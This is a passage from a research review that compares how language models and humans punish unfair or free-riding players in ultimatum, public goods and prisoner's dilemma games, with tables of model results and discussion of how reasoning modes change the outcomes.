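- In the ultimatum game, the model had no points and its partner had 100. The prompt asked for the smallest offer the model would accept. Li and Shirado counted a higher minimum as stronger punishment.
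- In the second-party game, both players started with 100 points and could give 50, which doubled on the way. The prompt told the model that it had given and its partner hadn't, which left the model with 50 points and the partner with 200. The model could then choose Option A, paying 6 points to remove 30 from the partner, or Option B, doing nothing.
- In the third-party game, three players started with 100 points each. Participant B took points from Participant C, so that C lost 50 and B gained 30. The model, as the onlooker, had the same two options against B.

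For the last two games, the score is the number of times in 100 that the model chose Option A. Each game described only one offence and one cost of punishing it, so we can't tell from the scores whether a model responds to the severity of the offence or the cost of punishing. No prompt described a player who had behaved well, so the games also didn't test whether models direct punishment at offenders.

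Every prompt also told the model that future interaction was uncertain. Li and Shirado wanted to keep models from treating the round as the last one, when players tend to become more selfish. But unlike a one-shot game, an uncertain future gives players a selfish reason to punish, which is to build a reputation for toughness.

### Less punishment in some pairs

The table gives the punishment results from the EMNLP version.

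| Model | Smallest acceptable offer (average, out of 100) | Punished as victim (times in 100) | Punished as onlooker (times in 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 6.8 | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 7.6 | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.0 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 21.9 | 79 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.1 | 92 | 97 |
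| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 22.1 | 74 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.5 | 96 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking on | 21.2 | 57 | 59 |

The second-party game fits Li and Shirado's conclusion best. The reasoning model punished less in all five pairs, by 9 to 39 points. In the third-party game, the OpenAI, Google and Qwen models punished much less with reasoning, while the DeepSeek and Claude models punished slightly more, with only five and three extra punishments. Gaps that large would appear by chance about 6% and 25% of the time. Both models already punished nearly every time without reasoning, which left little room for an increase but would not have prevented a large drop like those in the other three models.

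In the ultimatum game, reasoning did not generally lower the minimum offer models would accept. Averaged over the five pairs, the minimum was 15.4 points without reasoning and 15.9 with it. R1's minimum was more than twice V3's, and Claude's rose a little with thinking on. Qwen's fell clearly, while the declines for the OpenAI and Google models were small enough to be due to chance.

By contrast, cooperation fell in every pair and every game. GPT-4o contributed to the public pot 96 times in 100, and o1 only 20 times. The count fell from 100 to 2 for Gemini, from 64 to 0 for Qwen, and only from 99 to 93 for Claude. In the dictator game, the average gift fell from 50 points to 10 for Qwen and from 49 to 28 for DeepSeek.

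The order of the options could explain part of the drop in punishment. Option A was the cooperative or punishing choice in every two-option game, and Li and Shirado acknowledge that language models can favour an answer because of its position. If reasoning weakens a habit of picking the first option, both cooperation and punishment will appear to fall. This can't be the main cause, since GPT-4o chose Option B 87 times in 100 in the second-party game. The other two games avoid the problem by asking for a number. Gifts fell in all five pairs in the dictator game, but minimum offers didn't consistently fall in the ultimatum game.

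### Strict as an onlooker, lenient as a victim

GPT-4o punished 98% of the time when someone took points from a stranger, but only 13% of the time when its own partner gave nothing in return for its gift. The 98% rate is consistent with the experiment by Cross and colleagues, in which every GPT-4o agent without a persona paid to punish.

The two games differ in more than who was harmed. Taking points is more clearly wrong than failing to give them. The penalty also has a different effect. Removing 30 points from the thief cancels exactly what they gained and returns them to 100. In the second-party game, the same penalty leaves the partner with 170 points and the model with 44, so a player who wants to put things right achieves little by giving up 6 points.

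These differences don't fully explain GPT-4o's leniency, because the other four non-reasoning models saw the same prompts and punished at least 90 times in 100 in both games. But GPT-4o is an extreme case of a wider pattern. None of the ten models punished more often as a victim than as an onlooker, whereas Zurich students did. One possible reason, which Li and Shirado didn't test, is that developers train assistants to be patient with people who treat them badly but to object when someone harms a third person.

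They ran no human sample either, so "less punishment" in their paper means less than another model from the same developer. Human experiments allow only a rough comparison. Between about 46% and 67% of onlookers punished clear breaches in the Zurich experiments and in the pooled sample of Henrich and colleagues. Each point those onlookers spent removed three points, while each point the models spent removed five. o1 and Qwen with thinking on both punished at a rate of 59%, which is within the human range, and the other eight models were above it. So where reasoning reduced third-party punishment most, it brought models that had punished more often than humans close to human rates.

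OpenAI's models look much more lenient than humans as victims. GPT-4o punished 13% of the time and o1 4%, while 66.7% of Zurich victims punished a partner for a similar breach. Reasoning can't be the main cause of this gap, because GPT-4o punished far less than the Zurich victims even without it.

### Does reasoning make models greedy?

Li and Shirado propose that non-reasoning models give and punish readily because both look like socially acceptable responses. They suggest that reasoning steers models towards their individual payoff, so models give and punish less once they calculate that doing either would lose them points.

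In two tests that didn't involve punishment, reasoning also made GPT-4o cooperate less. In the public goods game, it cooperated in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in 33% when told to write out 15 reasoning steps before deciding, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. In one five-step example, the model clarified its objective, compared the consequences of cooperating and defecting, and finished by allowing for uncertainty and maximizing self-interest. In a separate test, asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by 57.7%. This result is less convincing because the model may take a request to reconsider as a sign that its first answer, which was nearly always to cooperate, was wrong.

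Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o agents gained 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. In mixed groups, o1 earned more at first by free riding, and GPT-4o then contributed less. Players could not punish one another in this experiment, so it measures how much groups lose from less cooperation, not from less punishment.

In an earlier version of the paper, Li and Shirado suggest that the generous first response may come from training with human feedback, which rewards cooperative answers. The greed might come from reasoning techniques, which partly descend from programs built to beat people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, and may carry over that competitive approach. This is speculative, and developers also train reasoning models on mathematics and programming problems, which have no opponent. A simpler possibility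 is that this training teaches models to look for the highest-scoring answer, and in a game described in points, the obvious score to maximize is their own.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this simpler account. Models with thinking enabled made more consistent choices than models without it, and when the prompt set no goal, they tended to maximize their expected gains. A small Qwen3 model with thinking on took a gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average payout exceeded the guaranteed sum. But a gamble has no victim and no wrongdoer, so a model that maximizes its winnings there might still give weight to fairness elsewhere.

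Greed alone doesn't easily explain DeepSeek-R1's behavior. It never cooperated in 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, which looks like pure self-interest. Yet it paid to punish the thief all 100 times, and it would have rejected offers that V3 would have accepted. A selfish player who expected no future rounds would do neither. R1 might have punished to build a reputation, since the prompt didn't rule out future rounds. But if self-interest can explain both more punishment and less, we can't use it to predict which a new model will show.

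### Do people punish less when they think?

The paper's title comes from *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, in which Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) reported ten studies where people who decided faster tended to cooperate more. The researchers argued that cooperation is intuitive and that people become more self-interested when they have time to reflect.

This claim is now disputed. The *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 new runs of one of the original experiments, in which some people had to decide quickly and others had to wait. People under time pressure contributed 8.6 percentage points more than the others in the original data, but 0.37 points less in the replications, which is effectively no difference. The original pattern reappeared, with a gap of about 10 points, only when the analysis excluded everyone who had missed the time limits, including 65.9% of the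 people under time pressure. If cooperative people decide faster, excluding slow responders leaves an unusually cooperative group, even if time pressure doesn't change anyone's decision.

Researchers have since turned to asking when intuition is generous, rather than whether it is generous in general. In *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?*, D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues (2026) had 652 people choose how to divide points among four players. Among people who habitually take others' perspectives, slower choices were slightly less generous. Slower choices were more generous among those who don't, but that difference could have been chance.

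These results are about giving, but several experiments on punishment found the opposite of what "calculated greed" would predict. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024), people played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner who was actually a computer program. After each round, players could pay 1 cent to take 10 cents from their partner. The researchers measured how often players who had cooperated punished partners who hadn't, adjusting for a general tendency to punish anyone.

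In the first experiment, with 206 people, a five-second limit reduced this kind of punishment and increased indiscriminate punishment. In the second, with 508 people, a 30-second pause to think increased the punishment of defectors. The people who paused also cooperated less, even though the pause came only before the punishment decision. R1 showed the same pattern of less cooperation and more punishment in two of Li and Shirado's three punishment games. But the effects in people were small, and a pause is only loosely comparable to a model writing out its reasoning.

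In the third experiment, all 527 people had to pause, but some had to think about whether punishing was profitable and others about fairness. Those who thought about profit punished defectors less than those who thought about fairness, even though both groups had the same time to think. Thinking could therefore increase or reduce punishment, depending on what people think about.

Results from other human studies conflict. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Time Pressure Weakens Social Norm Maintenance in Third-Party Punishment*, tested 31 students at Liaoning Normal University in China as onlookers. The students punished the most unfair splits about 88% of the time without a time limit and 79% with one. *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* similarly reports that people distracted by a second task punished defectors less. But *Potential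 influence of decision time on punishment behavior and its evaluation* reports that players in a one-round public goods game took an average of 518 yen from a selfish player when they decided quickly and 368 yen when they deliberated. Philippsen and colleagues also describe the evidence from ultimatum games as inconsistent. Human research therefore gives no firm reason to expect that reasoning will make a model punish less.

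### What reasoning models think about

If the content of the reasoning matters in models too, reasoning models from different developers may differ more than their shared label suggests. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined 8,807 private thoughts that agents wrote before acting in a task where they could help one another without giving anything up. Explicit reasoning for withholding cooperation appeared in 39.3% of the thoughts from OpenAI's o3 and in none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. A model's written thoughts may justify a choice more than they cause it, but this gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning always makes models more self-interested.

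Lei and colleagues' onlooker game included reasoning and non-reasoning models from both Alibaba and DeepSeek. A larger Qwen3 model punished less in its thinking version than in its ordinary one, while DeepSeek's R1 punished somewhat more than the version of V3 in that study. Li and Shirado's third-party game showed the same split between the two developers, even though its rules, prompts and personas were different. This agreement makes it more likely that the effect of reasoning depends on how a developer trains its models.

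Reasoning may also make models more responsive to future gains. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents that could gossip about one another's behaviour generally cooperated more when future rounds counted for more, and this effect was stronger in reasoning models. Li and Shirado left the future uncertain, which may partly explain why their reasoning models behaved selfishly. However, *Corrupted by Reasoning* describes reasoning models that free-ride even in groups that can punish them.

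The cleanest way to isolate the effect of reasoning is to switch it on and off within one model, as Li and Shirado did for Claude and Qwen. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) applies this design to five newer models and 100 moral scenarios, and reports systematic changes in their verdicts. But the models give up nothing when they deliver a verdict, so to settle the question here, the design would need to make them give up something to punish.

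Discussion among agents differs from one model's private reasoning, but it also seems to steer models away from costly punishment. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed what rules to adopt in 30 runs across three environments. They proposed many penalties, all to be applied by an overseer or the simulation itself. No group proposed that members pay to punish one another. An overseer spares each agent the cost of enforcement, so these proposals could reflect either self-interest or a sensible preference for orderly justice.

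Newer reasoning models do react to bad treatment when they lose little by doing so. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that reasoning versions of Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with partners who tried to exploit them. This gap was generally wider than in non-reasoning models. *The Memory Curse* (2026) similarly links explicit reasoning to systematic retaliation in repeated games. Without explicit reasoning, cooperation collapsed in some runs and survived in others. In both papers, the models retaliated by withholding cooperation, which usually saves a player points in that round, whereas costly punishment always uses up some of the punisher's points.

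## Do models punish those who treat them unfairly?

Victims can give up a payoff to punish someone who treated them unfairly, as a responder does by rejecting an ultimatum offer, or they can stop cooperating with that person. The broadest study of recent models measured the second response, but a model can show one without the other. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, almost never cooperated with a player who had just defected, yet it would have accepted nearly any ultimatum offer.

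### The smallest offer a model will accept

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models for the smallest share of a sum they would accept in an ultimatum game. The sum was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000, and the proposer was either a person or another AI model. The model played for itself in half of the prompts and advised a user on the lowest share to accept in the other half. The prompts included no persona, and the economists generally repeated each one 50 to 100 times.

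A model's stated minimum implies its answer to every offer, because it should reject anything below that amount. The table gives the minimums as percentages of the sum. The figures for $10 and $10,000 come from a straight line through each model's answers. The last column covers only the prompts in which the model played for itself.

| Model | Average minimum | Minimum at $10 | Minimum at $10,000 | Change if a person proposes instead of an AI (points) |
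|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | +0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 5.9% | 14.1% | −25.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8% | 20.4% | 3.1% | −9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 16.5% | 23.7% | 3.8% | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3% | 43.2% | 28.6% | +43.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7% | 46.1% | 47.3% | +0.3 |

GPT-5 mini behaved almost exactly like the selfish responder of economic theory, who accepts any positive amount. Its minimum acceptable offer was lower than the 6.8 points out of 100 recorded for o1, an older OpenAI model, in Li and Shirado's version of the game. At the other extreme, Mistral 7B's minimum was nearly half, although its answers varied a lot between runs.

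Higher stakes made three of the models more willing to accept a small share. The minimum share Gemma would accept fell from about a fifth of $10 to about 3% of $10,000, though in dollars it rose from about $2 to about $310. Rejecting a 10% offer always destroys nine dollars of the proposer's money for each dollar the responder gives up, so that ratio can't explain the falling percentage. But the responder gives up more dollars as the stake grows, so Gemma and the DeepSeek model seem to have taken the total cost of punishing into account. The dollars were imaginary in every prompt in this study.

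The models' minimum acceptable share also depended on whether the proposer was a person or an AI, but not in a consistent direction. The clearest example is Meta's two Llama models. The smaller model's minimum was at least half in nearly every setting except when it played for itself against another AI, where it fell from about 23% of a $10 sum to roughly nothing for $10,000. The larger model's minimum was below 8% in every setting except that one, where it rose from about 2% to about half. So we can't conclude that models in general accept less from people than from other AI models, or the reverse.

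The DeepSeek model's minimum was about 11 points lower when it advised a user than when it played for itself. This isn't necessarily a sign of leniency. Rejecting a poor offer would lose the user money, so the model may just have been looking after the user's interests. The prompts in which a model plays for itself are a better measure of its own willingness to punish.

### Would people reject the same offers?

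Araujo and Uhlig did not test people, so they assumed that a human responder would accept any offer of 25% or more. On that assumption, four of their six models punished less than people on average, and the small Llama and Mistral punished more.

Henrich and colleagues found that 56.5% of human responders rejected an offer of 10% when a day's wage was at stake. The nearest stake for the models is $100, where the average minimum acceptable offer was about 38% for the small Llama, 47% for Mistral, 17% for the DeepSeek model and 15% for Gemma, so all four would typically reject a 10% offer. The larger Llama, with a minimum of about 9%, would typically accept it, and GPT-5 mini would accept it almost every time. GPT-5 mini's rejection rate at this offer is therefore more than 50 percentage points below the human rate.

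The comparison changes with the size of the offer. The DeepSeek model and Gemma would also typically accept 20%, although earlier research found that people are very likely to reject offers below 25%. Mistral would typically reject 40%, although people offer only slightly more on average. A single model can thus punish mean offers too much and moderately unfair ones too little.

The minimum a model states in advance may also differ from what it accepts when it receives an actual offer. Human experiments that use the strategy method have the same weakness, but participants' answers are binding and determine what they are paid, whereas the models' answers were not binding.

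### Leniency without ignorance

GPT-5 mini seems to have learned that people usually reject low offers, so ignorance of this is probably not why it accepts them. When it divided $10 on its own behalf, it offered another AI about 7% and a person about 18%. Many people would still reject 18%, but the higher offer suggests that the model takes account of the risk that a person will punish.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 20 models reproduce human behaviour, including much newer models, up to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, both released in July 2026. The human choices come from MobLab, a platform for running economic games, which recorded them between 2015 and 2023 from players from more than 50 countries.

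The benchmark treats a model's answers as predictions of what people do. But in the ultimatum game, the model is told that it is a player and asked for the smallest amount out of $100 that "you" would accept, not for a prediction. Its answers could therefore reflect its prediction of how people behave, how it would behave as a player, or a mixture of the two.

Huang and colleagues score the models' answers by their Wasserstein distance from the human ones, which is the average number of dollars a model's answers would have to shift for their distribution to match the human distribution. Among general-purpose models, DeepSeek V3.2 came closest, at 7.6, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 14.2, Claude Opus 4.6 at 23.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 29.2. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored 32.4.

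These distances show that most models differed a lot from people, but not whether they were harsher or more lenient. Three models could have identical scores because all three gave the same answer nearly every time. That answer could be $1 if the people in the sample asked for about $33 on average, or $50 if they asked for about $18. GPT-5 mini's tiny minimum makes $1 more likely for OpenAI's models, but the published distances aren't enough to confirm it.

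In a second test, the prompt listed one real person's choices in other games, presented as the model's own past choices, before asking for a minimum offer. GPT-5.4's distance from people fell from 32.4 to 5.2, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 29.2 to 3.4, the lowest of any model. The Claude models improved much less. Opus 5's distance, for example, fell from 14.2 to 11.6.

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore produce a realistic spread of human minimums when they had a person to imitate, but not by default. In another test, covering all the games, Huang and colleagues asked models to write out the whole distribution of human choices. GPT-5.4's average distance was 9.4, compared with 31.4 when it answered as a player. A model can evidently know how people punish without punishing as they do, so how accurately it predicts human behaviour is a poor guide to how it will act.

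### Sadness and disgust

Emotion is one of the standard explanations for why people reject money. Studies have found that sad people reject unfair offers more often than happy or neutral people do, and that disgust also makes rejection more likely. Tak and colleagues tested whether the same is true of small and medium-sized open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families.

Unlike Araujo and Uhlig, they showed the models actual offers. The sums ranged from $5 to $15, and the offers covered every whole-dollar amount from $1 to just under half the sum, for a total of 47 unfair splits. The models answered each offer with one word, "accept" or "reject".

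They induced emotions in two ways. They either described the emotion in the prompt and asked the model to adopt it, or, without changing the prompt, added a pattern associated with the emotion to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. The second method is useful because a prompt such as "you feel disgusted" can reveal what the experimenter expects. Across the paper's tasks, emotional prompts tended to produce large and sometimes extreme changes. In a gambling task, for example, even mild fear in the prompt made a Qwen3 model refuse nearly every gamble. Changing the activations had smaller and less reliable effects, but they looked more like human ones.

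In the ultimatum game, sadness and disgust made most of the models reject more offers. In the version of Olmo3 without extended reasoning, the effects were weaker or reversed. This fits the finding from the onlooker games that asking a model to rate its feelings made it punish more. In both cases, something other than the offer or the price of punishing changed the punishment rate.

Tak and colleagues suggest that the result is consistent because the ultimatum game is so well known that the models may have learned from their training data how sad or disgusted people play it. The study compares each model with its own neutral state rather than with a human sample, so it shows that emotion can make a model stricter, but not whether the model becomes as strict as a person. Because every offer was unfair, we also can't tell whether an emotional model rejects more unfair offers in particular or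 more offers of any kind.

### Retaliation in repeated games

Most evidence about how recent models treat an opponent who has wronged them comes from repeated games. In Affonso's study of 25 models, ten of the 38 games measured cooperation, and four of those were versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator nothing. The prompt included the length of the game, ten rounds, and everything that had happened so far.

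Affonso calculated how often each model cooperated right after its opponent had cooperated and right after its opponent had defected, then used these rates to sort the models into types. Strict reciprocators cooperate more than 60% of the time after cooperation but less than 10% of the time after defection. Grudge-holders also cooperate more than 60% of the time after cooperation, but less than 3% of the time after defection. Moderate and weak reciprocators also cooperate more after cooperation than after defection, but the difference is smaller. Unconditional defectors rarely cooperate in either case, and anti-reciprocators cooperate more after defection than after cooperation.

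| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection | Difference (points) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 74.7 | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 62.4 | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 60.0 | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-5.3 | 34.0% | 1.8% | 32.2 | Weak reciprocator |
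| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 27.9 | Moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 7.7 | Unconditional defector |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 | Unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 | Anti-reciprocator |

Most of these models appear to punish defection. Claude Opus 4.6 and the Gemini models stopped cooperating almost every time an opponent defected. Reasoning made no consistent difference. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, forgave defection more often than its V3 model (22.8% compared with 8.8%), while Gemini 2.5 Flash forgave less often with thinking on.

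The distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is unreliable for the largest models. To save money, Affonso ran only one trial of each game against each pre-programmed opponent for the nine frontier models, compared with five for the other 16, so their rates after defection depend on very few choices. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in about 8 of 179 rounds after a defection, Gemini 3 Pro in about 5 of 181 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 1 of 243. The difference between 8 and 5 could easily be due to chance. The labels are also inconsistent. GPT-4.1 cooperated 72.2% of the time after cooperation and 1.5% after defection, which fits the definition of a grudge-holder, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator.

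There is no human baseline for these rates either. Affonso cites an average cooperation rate of about 37% for people in one-round prisoner's dilemmas, but gives no figure for how often people cooperate after a defection. The results therefore only compare models with one another and can't show whether models punish less or more than people do.

### When retaliation pays

A bigger problem is that defecting against a defector usually earns more. In the next round, defecting earns 1 point rather than 0 if the opponent defects again, and 5 points rather than 3 if the opponent returns to cooperation. A model with no interest in fairness would therefore defect too.

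A model may rarely cooperate after a defection for reasons other than punishment. GPT-5 mini cooperated after 2.8% of defections, the same rate as Gemini 3 Pro, but it also cooperated after only 10.5% of its opponents' cooperative moves, so it was hardly reacting to how they treated it. In the ultimatum game, where punishing an unfair proposer means giving up money, GPT-5 mini accepted almost any offer. Self-interest predicts both results, but a wish to punish unfairness predicts only the low cooperation after defection.

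The difference between the two cooperation rates is more informative, because it shows whether a model responds to how it is treated. Claude Opus 4.6 clearly does, and GPT-5 Nano doesn't. Llama 3.3 70B cooperates slightly more when it is treated worse, which is consistent with the ultimatum game, where it accepts very low offers in most settings.

But a large difference can also come from self-interest, because the games lasted ten rounds. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first time the model defects, and then defects for the rest of the game. A model that defects from the start earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. A model that always cooperates earns 30. The best plan, which earns 32, is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, when the opponent can no longer respond. A purely selfish player would therefore cooperate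 with cooperative opponents for most of the game and defect against defectors.

Gemini 3 Pro's choices fit this plan well. It cooperated in 54.1% of its games in the ninth round and in none in the tenth and last round. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation also fell to zero in the last round. Both models' earlier retaliation may have been part of a strategy for earning points rather than a response to unfairness.

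Claude Opus 4.6's behavior is harder to explain this way, because it still cooperated in the tenth round in 56.9% of its games. Each time, it earned less than it could have by defecting, with no later round to make up the loss. Affonso interprets this as cooperation for its own sake, although he notes that the model may not have thought through what the last round meant. Either way, it shows that Claude would give up points to be kind to a partner, but not that it would do so to punish one, because withholding cooperation from a defector saved it points in that round.

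### Separating punishment from self-interest

One of the opponents Affonso programmed for the prisoner's dilemma offers a better test. It defects in the first round and then copies the model's previous move. A model that always cooperates scores nothing in the first round and 3 points in each of the other nine, for 27 in total. A model that starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's previous move ends up taking turns defecting with its opponent and earns 25. A model that never cooperates again after the first defection earns only 13.

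Retaliating against this opponent gains points in the round but loses points over the whole game. A model that kept retaliating after seeing how the opponent behaved would be either giving up points to punish or playing badly. The published rates after defection combine all the opponents, so they mix these cases with games against an opponent that always defects, where retaliation is the best response.

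A one-round ultimatum game makes punishment easier to identify. A responder who rejects an offer gives up money and has no later round in which to recover it, so rejection can't be a way of earning more. It could still come from a misunderstanding or from a learned habit of giving the answer that sounds fair.

Affonso's 38 games included an ultimatum game and a third-party punishment game. His measures included a rejection rate, but neither the paper nor its supplement gives rejection or punishment rates for any model. The results for the fairness games concern what models offered. The Claude models proposed between 40% and 50% of the sum, close to the human average of 40%, while OpenAI's newest models proposed less.

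Rejection rates from the public dataset would still need careful interpretation. Most of the paper's games lasted ten rounds, and it doesn't list the ultimatum game among the exceptions. If a responder faces the same proposer ten times, rejecting a poor offer early may bring better offers later. Only a rejection in the final round would certainly cost the model money. The frontier models played one trial per opponent, so each would have only a handful of final rounds.

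## Do models punish free riders in groups?

When someone in a group punishes a free rider, everyone gains if the free rider starts contributing, but only the punisher gives up part of their own payoff to punish. Each member therefore does best by letting someone else punish, a problem that doesn't arise between two players. Models from 2025 and earlier have played games with this problem in groups of four to twelve. Many rewarded more than they punished, punished the wrong members or hardly punished at all, but a few of their groups cooperated as well as human groups do.

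### How punishment holds a group together

Contributions decline without punishment partly because many people will contribute only as long as others do. When they notice a free rider, they can respond only by contributing less, which also hurts the members who still contribute and gives them a reason to cut back. Punishment lets them penalize the free rider alone. If free riders expect punishment and start to contribute, there is little left to punish, so a group that enforces its rule well can have a very low punishment rate.

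In an experiment published in *Science* in 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had 84 participants choose each round between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group with no sanctions. Most avoided the sanctioning group at first, but nearly everyone eventually moved there and contributed heavily.

Punishment only has this effect if it falls on free riders. In some of the 16 groups of participants that Herrmann and colleagues tested around the world, antisocial punishment was strong enough to cancel the benefit of allowing punishment. One explanation is that free riders who have lost tokens retaliate against the contributors they hold responsible.

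Even well-aimed punishment can leave a group worse off. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested 7,100 people in 360 conditions. It varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size and whether members could talk, and ran each design with and without punishment. Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of people's tokens in the first wave of games and from 74% to 82% in the second.

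Punishment lowered groups' average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. In the second wave, average earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect varied widely between designs. Among 20 randomly chosen designs that the second wave repeated 8 to 12 times each, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst case and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best.

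The best predictor of whether punishment would help a group was whether its members could communicate. The length of the game also mattered, but how much depended on communication. A model that rarely punishes could therefore help one group and harm another with the same behavior.

### Models that reward instead

*Corrupted by Reasoning*, presented at the language-modelling conference COLM in 2025, adapts the experiment of Gürerk and colleagues to language models. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose a group with or without sanctions and contributed up to 20 tokens, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided among that group's members. Agents in the sanctioning group could then spend up to 20 more tokens punishing or rewarding one another. Each token spent took 3 tokens from the target if used to punish, or gave the target 1 if used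 to reward.

The researchers ran the games between January and March 2025 and gave the agents no personas or goals. The last column of the table is an estimate based on their published averages.

| Player | Average contribution (out of 20) | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Punishment tokens per agent per round (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
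| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 2.6 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100.0% | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 0.9 |

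People punished 1.66 times for every reward, whereas every model rewarded more than it punished. Llama still contributed as much as people did. The other models contributed less, especially the reasoning models. However, two of the reasoning models, o1-preview and o3-mini with high reasoning, each played only one game.

The ratio of punishments to rewards is a poor measure of leniency, because a model can have a low ratio by punishing rarely or by rewarding a lot. The models' earnings help distinguish these cases. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. Without any punishment, Llama's average contribution would have earned each agent 51.2 tokens per round. The agents earned 46.8, which is 4.4 fewer and corresponds to about 1.1 punishment tokens per agent per round. By the same calculation, o1-mini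 spent slightly less on punishment than Llama, although its ratio was ten times as high.

If the ratio counts tokens, Llama's agents also gave away between 15 and 20 reward tokens each per round, nearly their whole allowance. Rewards that large can make free riding unprofitable, as punishment can. Suppose six of the seven agents contribute everything. The seventh earns 32 tokens from the pot by doing the same and 47.4 in total by contributing nothing, so free riding gains 15.4. The others could cancel this gain by spending one token each on punishment, which would take 18 from the free rider. Alternatively, each could give 3 tokens to every other full contributor and none to the free rider, who would then miss out on 18.

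Withholding rewards in this way is norm enforcement, because the free rider loses more than they gain by breaking the rule. It also suits this game, since members who all contribute get back the tokens they give away. But agents who reward everyone regardless of contribution don't enforce the norm, and they could have the same ratio of punishments to rewards as agents who withhold rewards from free riders.

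The researchers question whether the models understand deterrence or simply favour positive interactions. Some of their evidence suggests Llama's cooperation didn't depend on punishment. Llama contributed 18.8 tokens on average when they cut the effect of a punishment token from 3 to 1, and 18.5 when they tripled its price. Each figure comes from a single game, but both are close to the original 18.7.

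Llama might also have contributed without rewards. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested a smaller Llama model, Llama 3.1 8B, in a game with no sanctions of any kind. By the tenth round, the agents were contributing 97% of their tokens.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) defines a norm as a pattern that members of a group maintain through their reactions to one another, including rewards and punishments. It proposes testing for a norm by removing the members' means of rewarding or punishing and watching whether the pattern disappears. If Llama's agents kept contributing after they could no longer reward one another, their rewards would look more like generosity than enforcement.

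The agents' written reasons suggest some caution about punishing. Among the models whose groups sustained cooperation, 85% of the explanations for punishments and rewards cited fostering cooperation, and 31% mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment. GPT-4o sorted these explanations into categories and was also one of the models studied. Its agents were the most clearly lenient. Nearly half of their contributions were below 15 tokens, and they hardly ever punished one another for contributing so little.

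The human preference for punishment may be less general than the figure of 1.66 suggests. In the games run by Alsobay and colleagues, people rewarded others 29,804 times and punished them 15,471 times, about one punishment for every two rewards. This isn't a fair comparison, because some games offered only one of the two options and the prices varied. But it shows that people also reward often when the game allows it, so a ratio of punishments to rewards below 1 isn't enough to show that a model behaves unlike people.

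### Punishing the contributors

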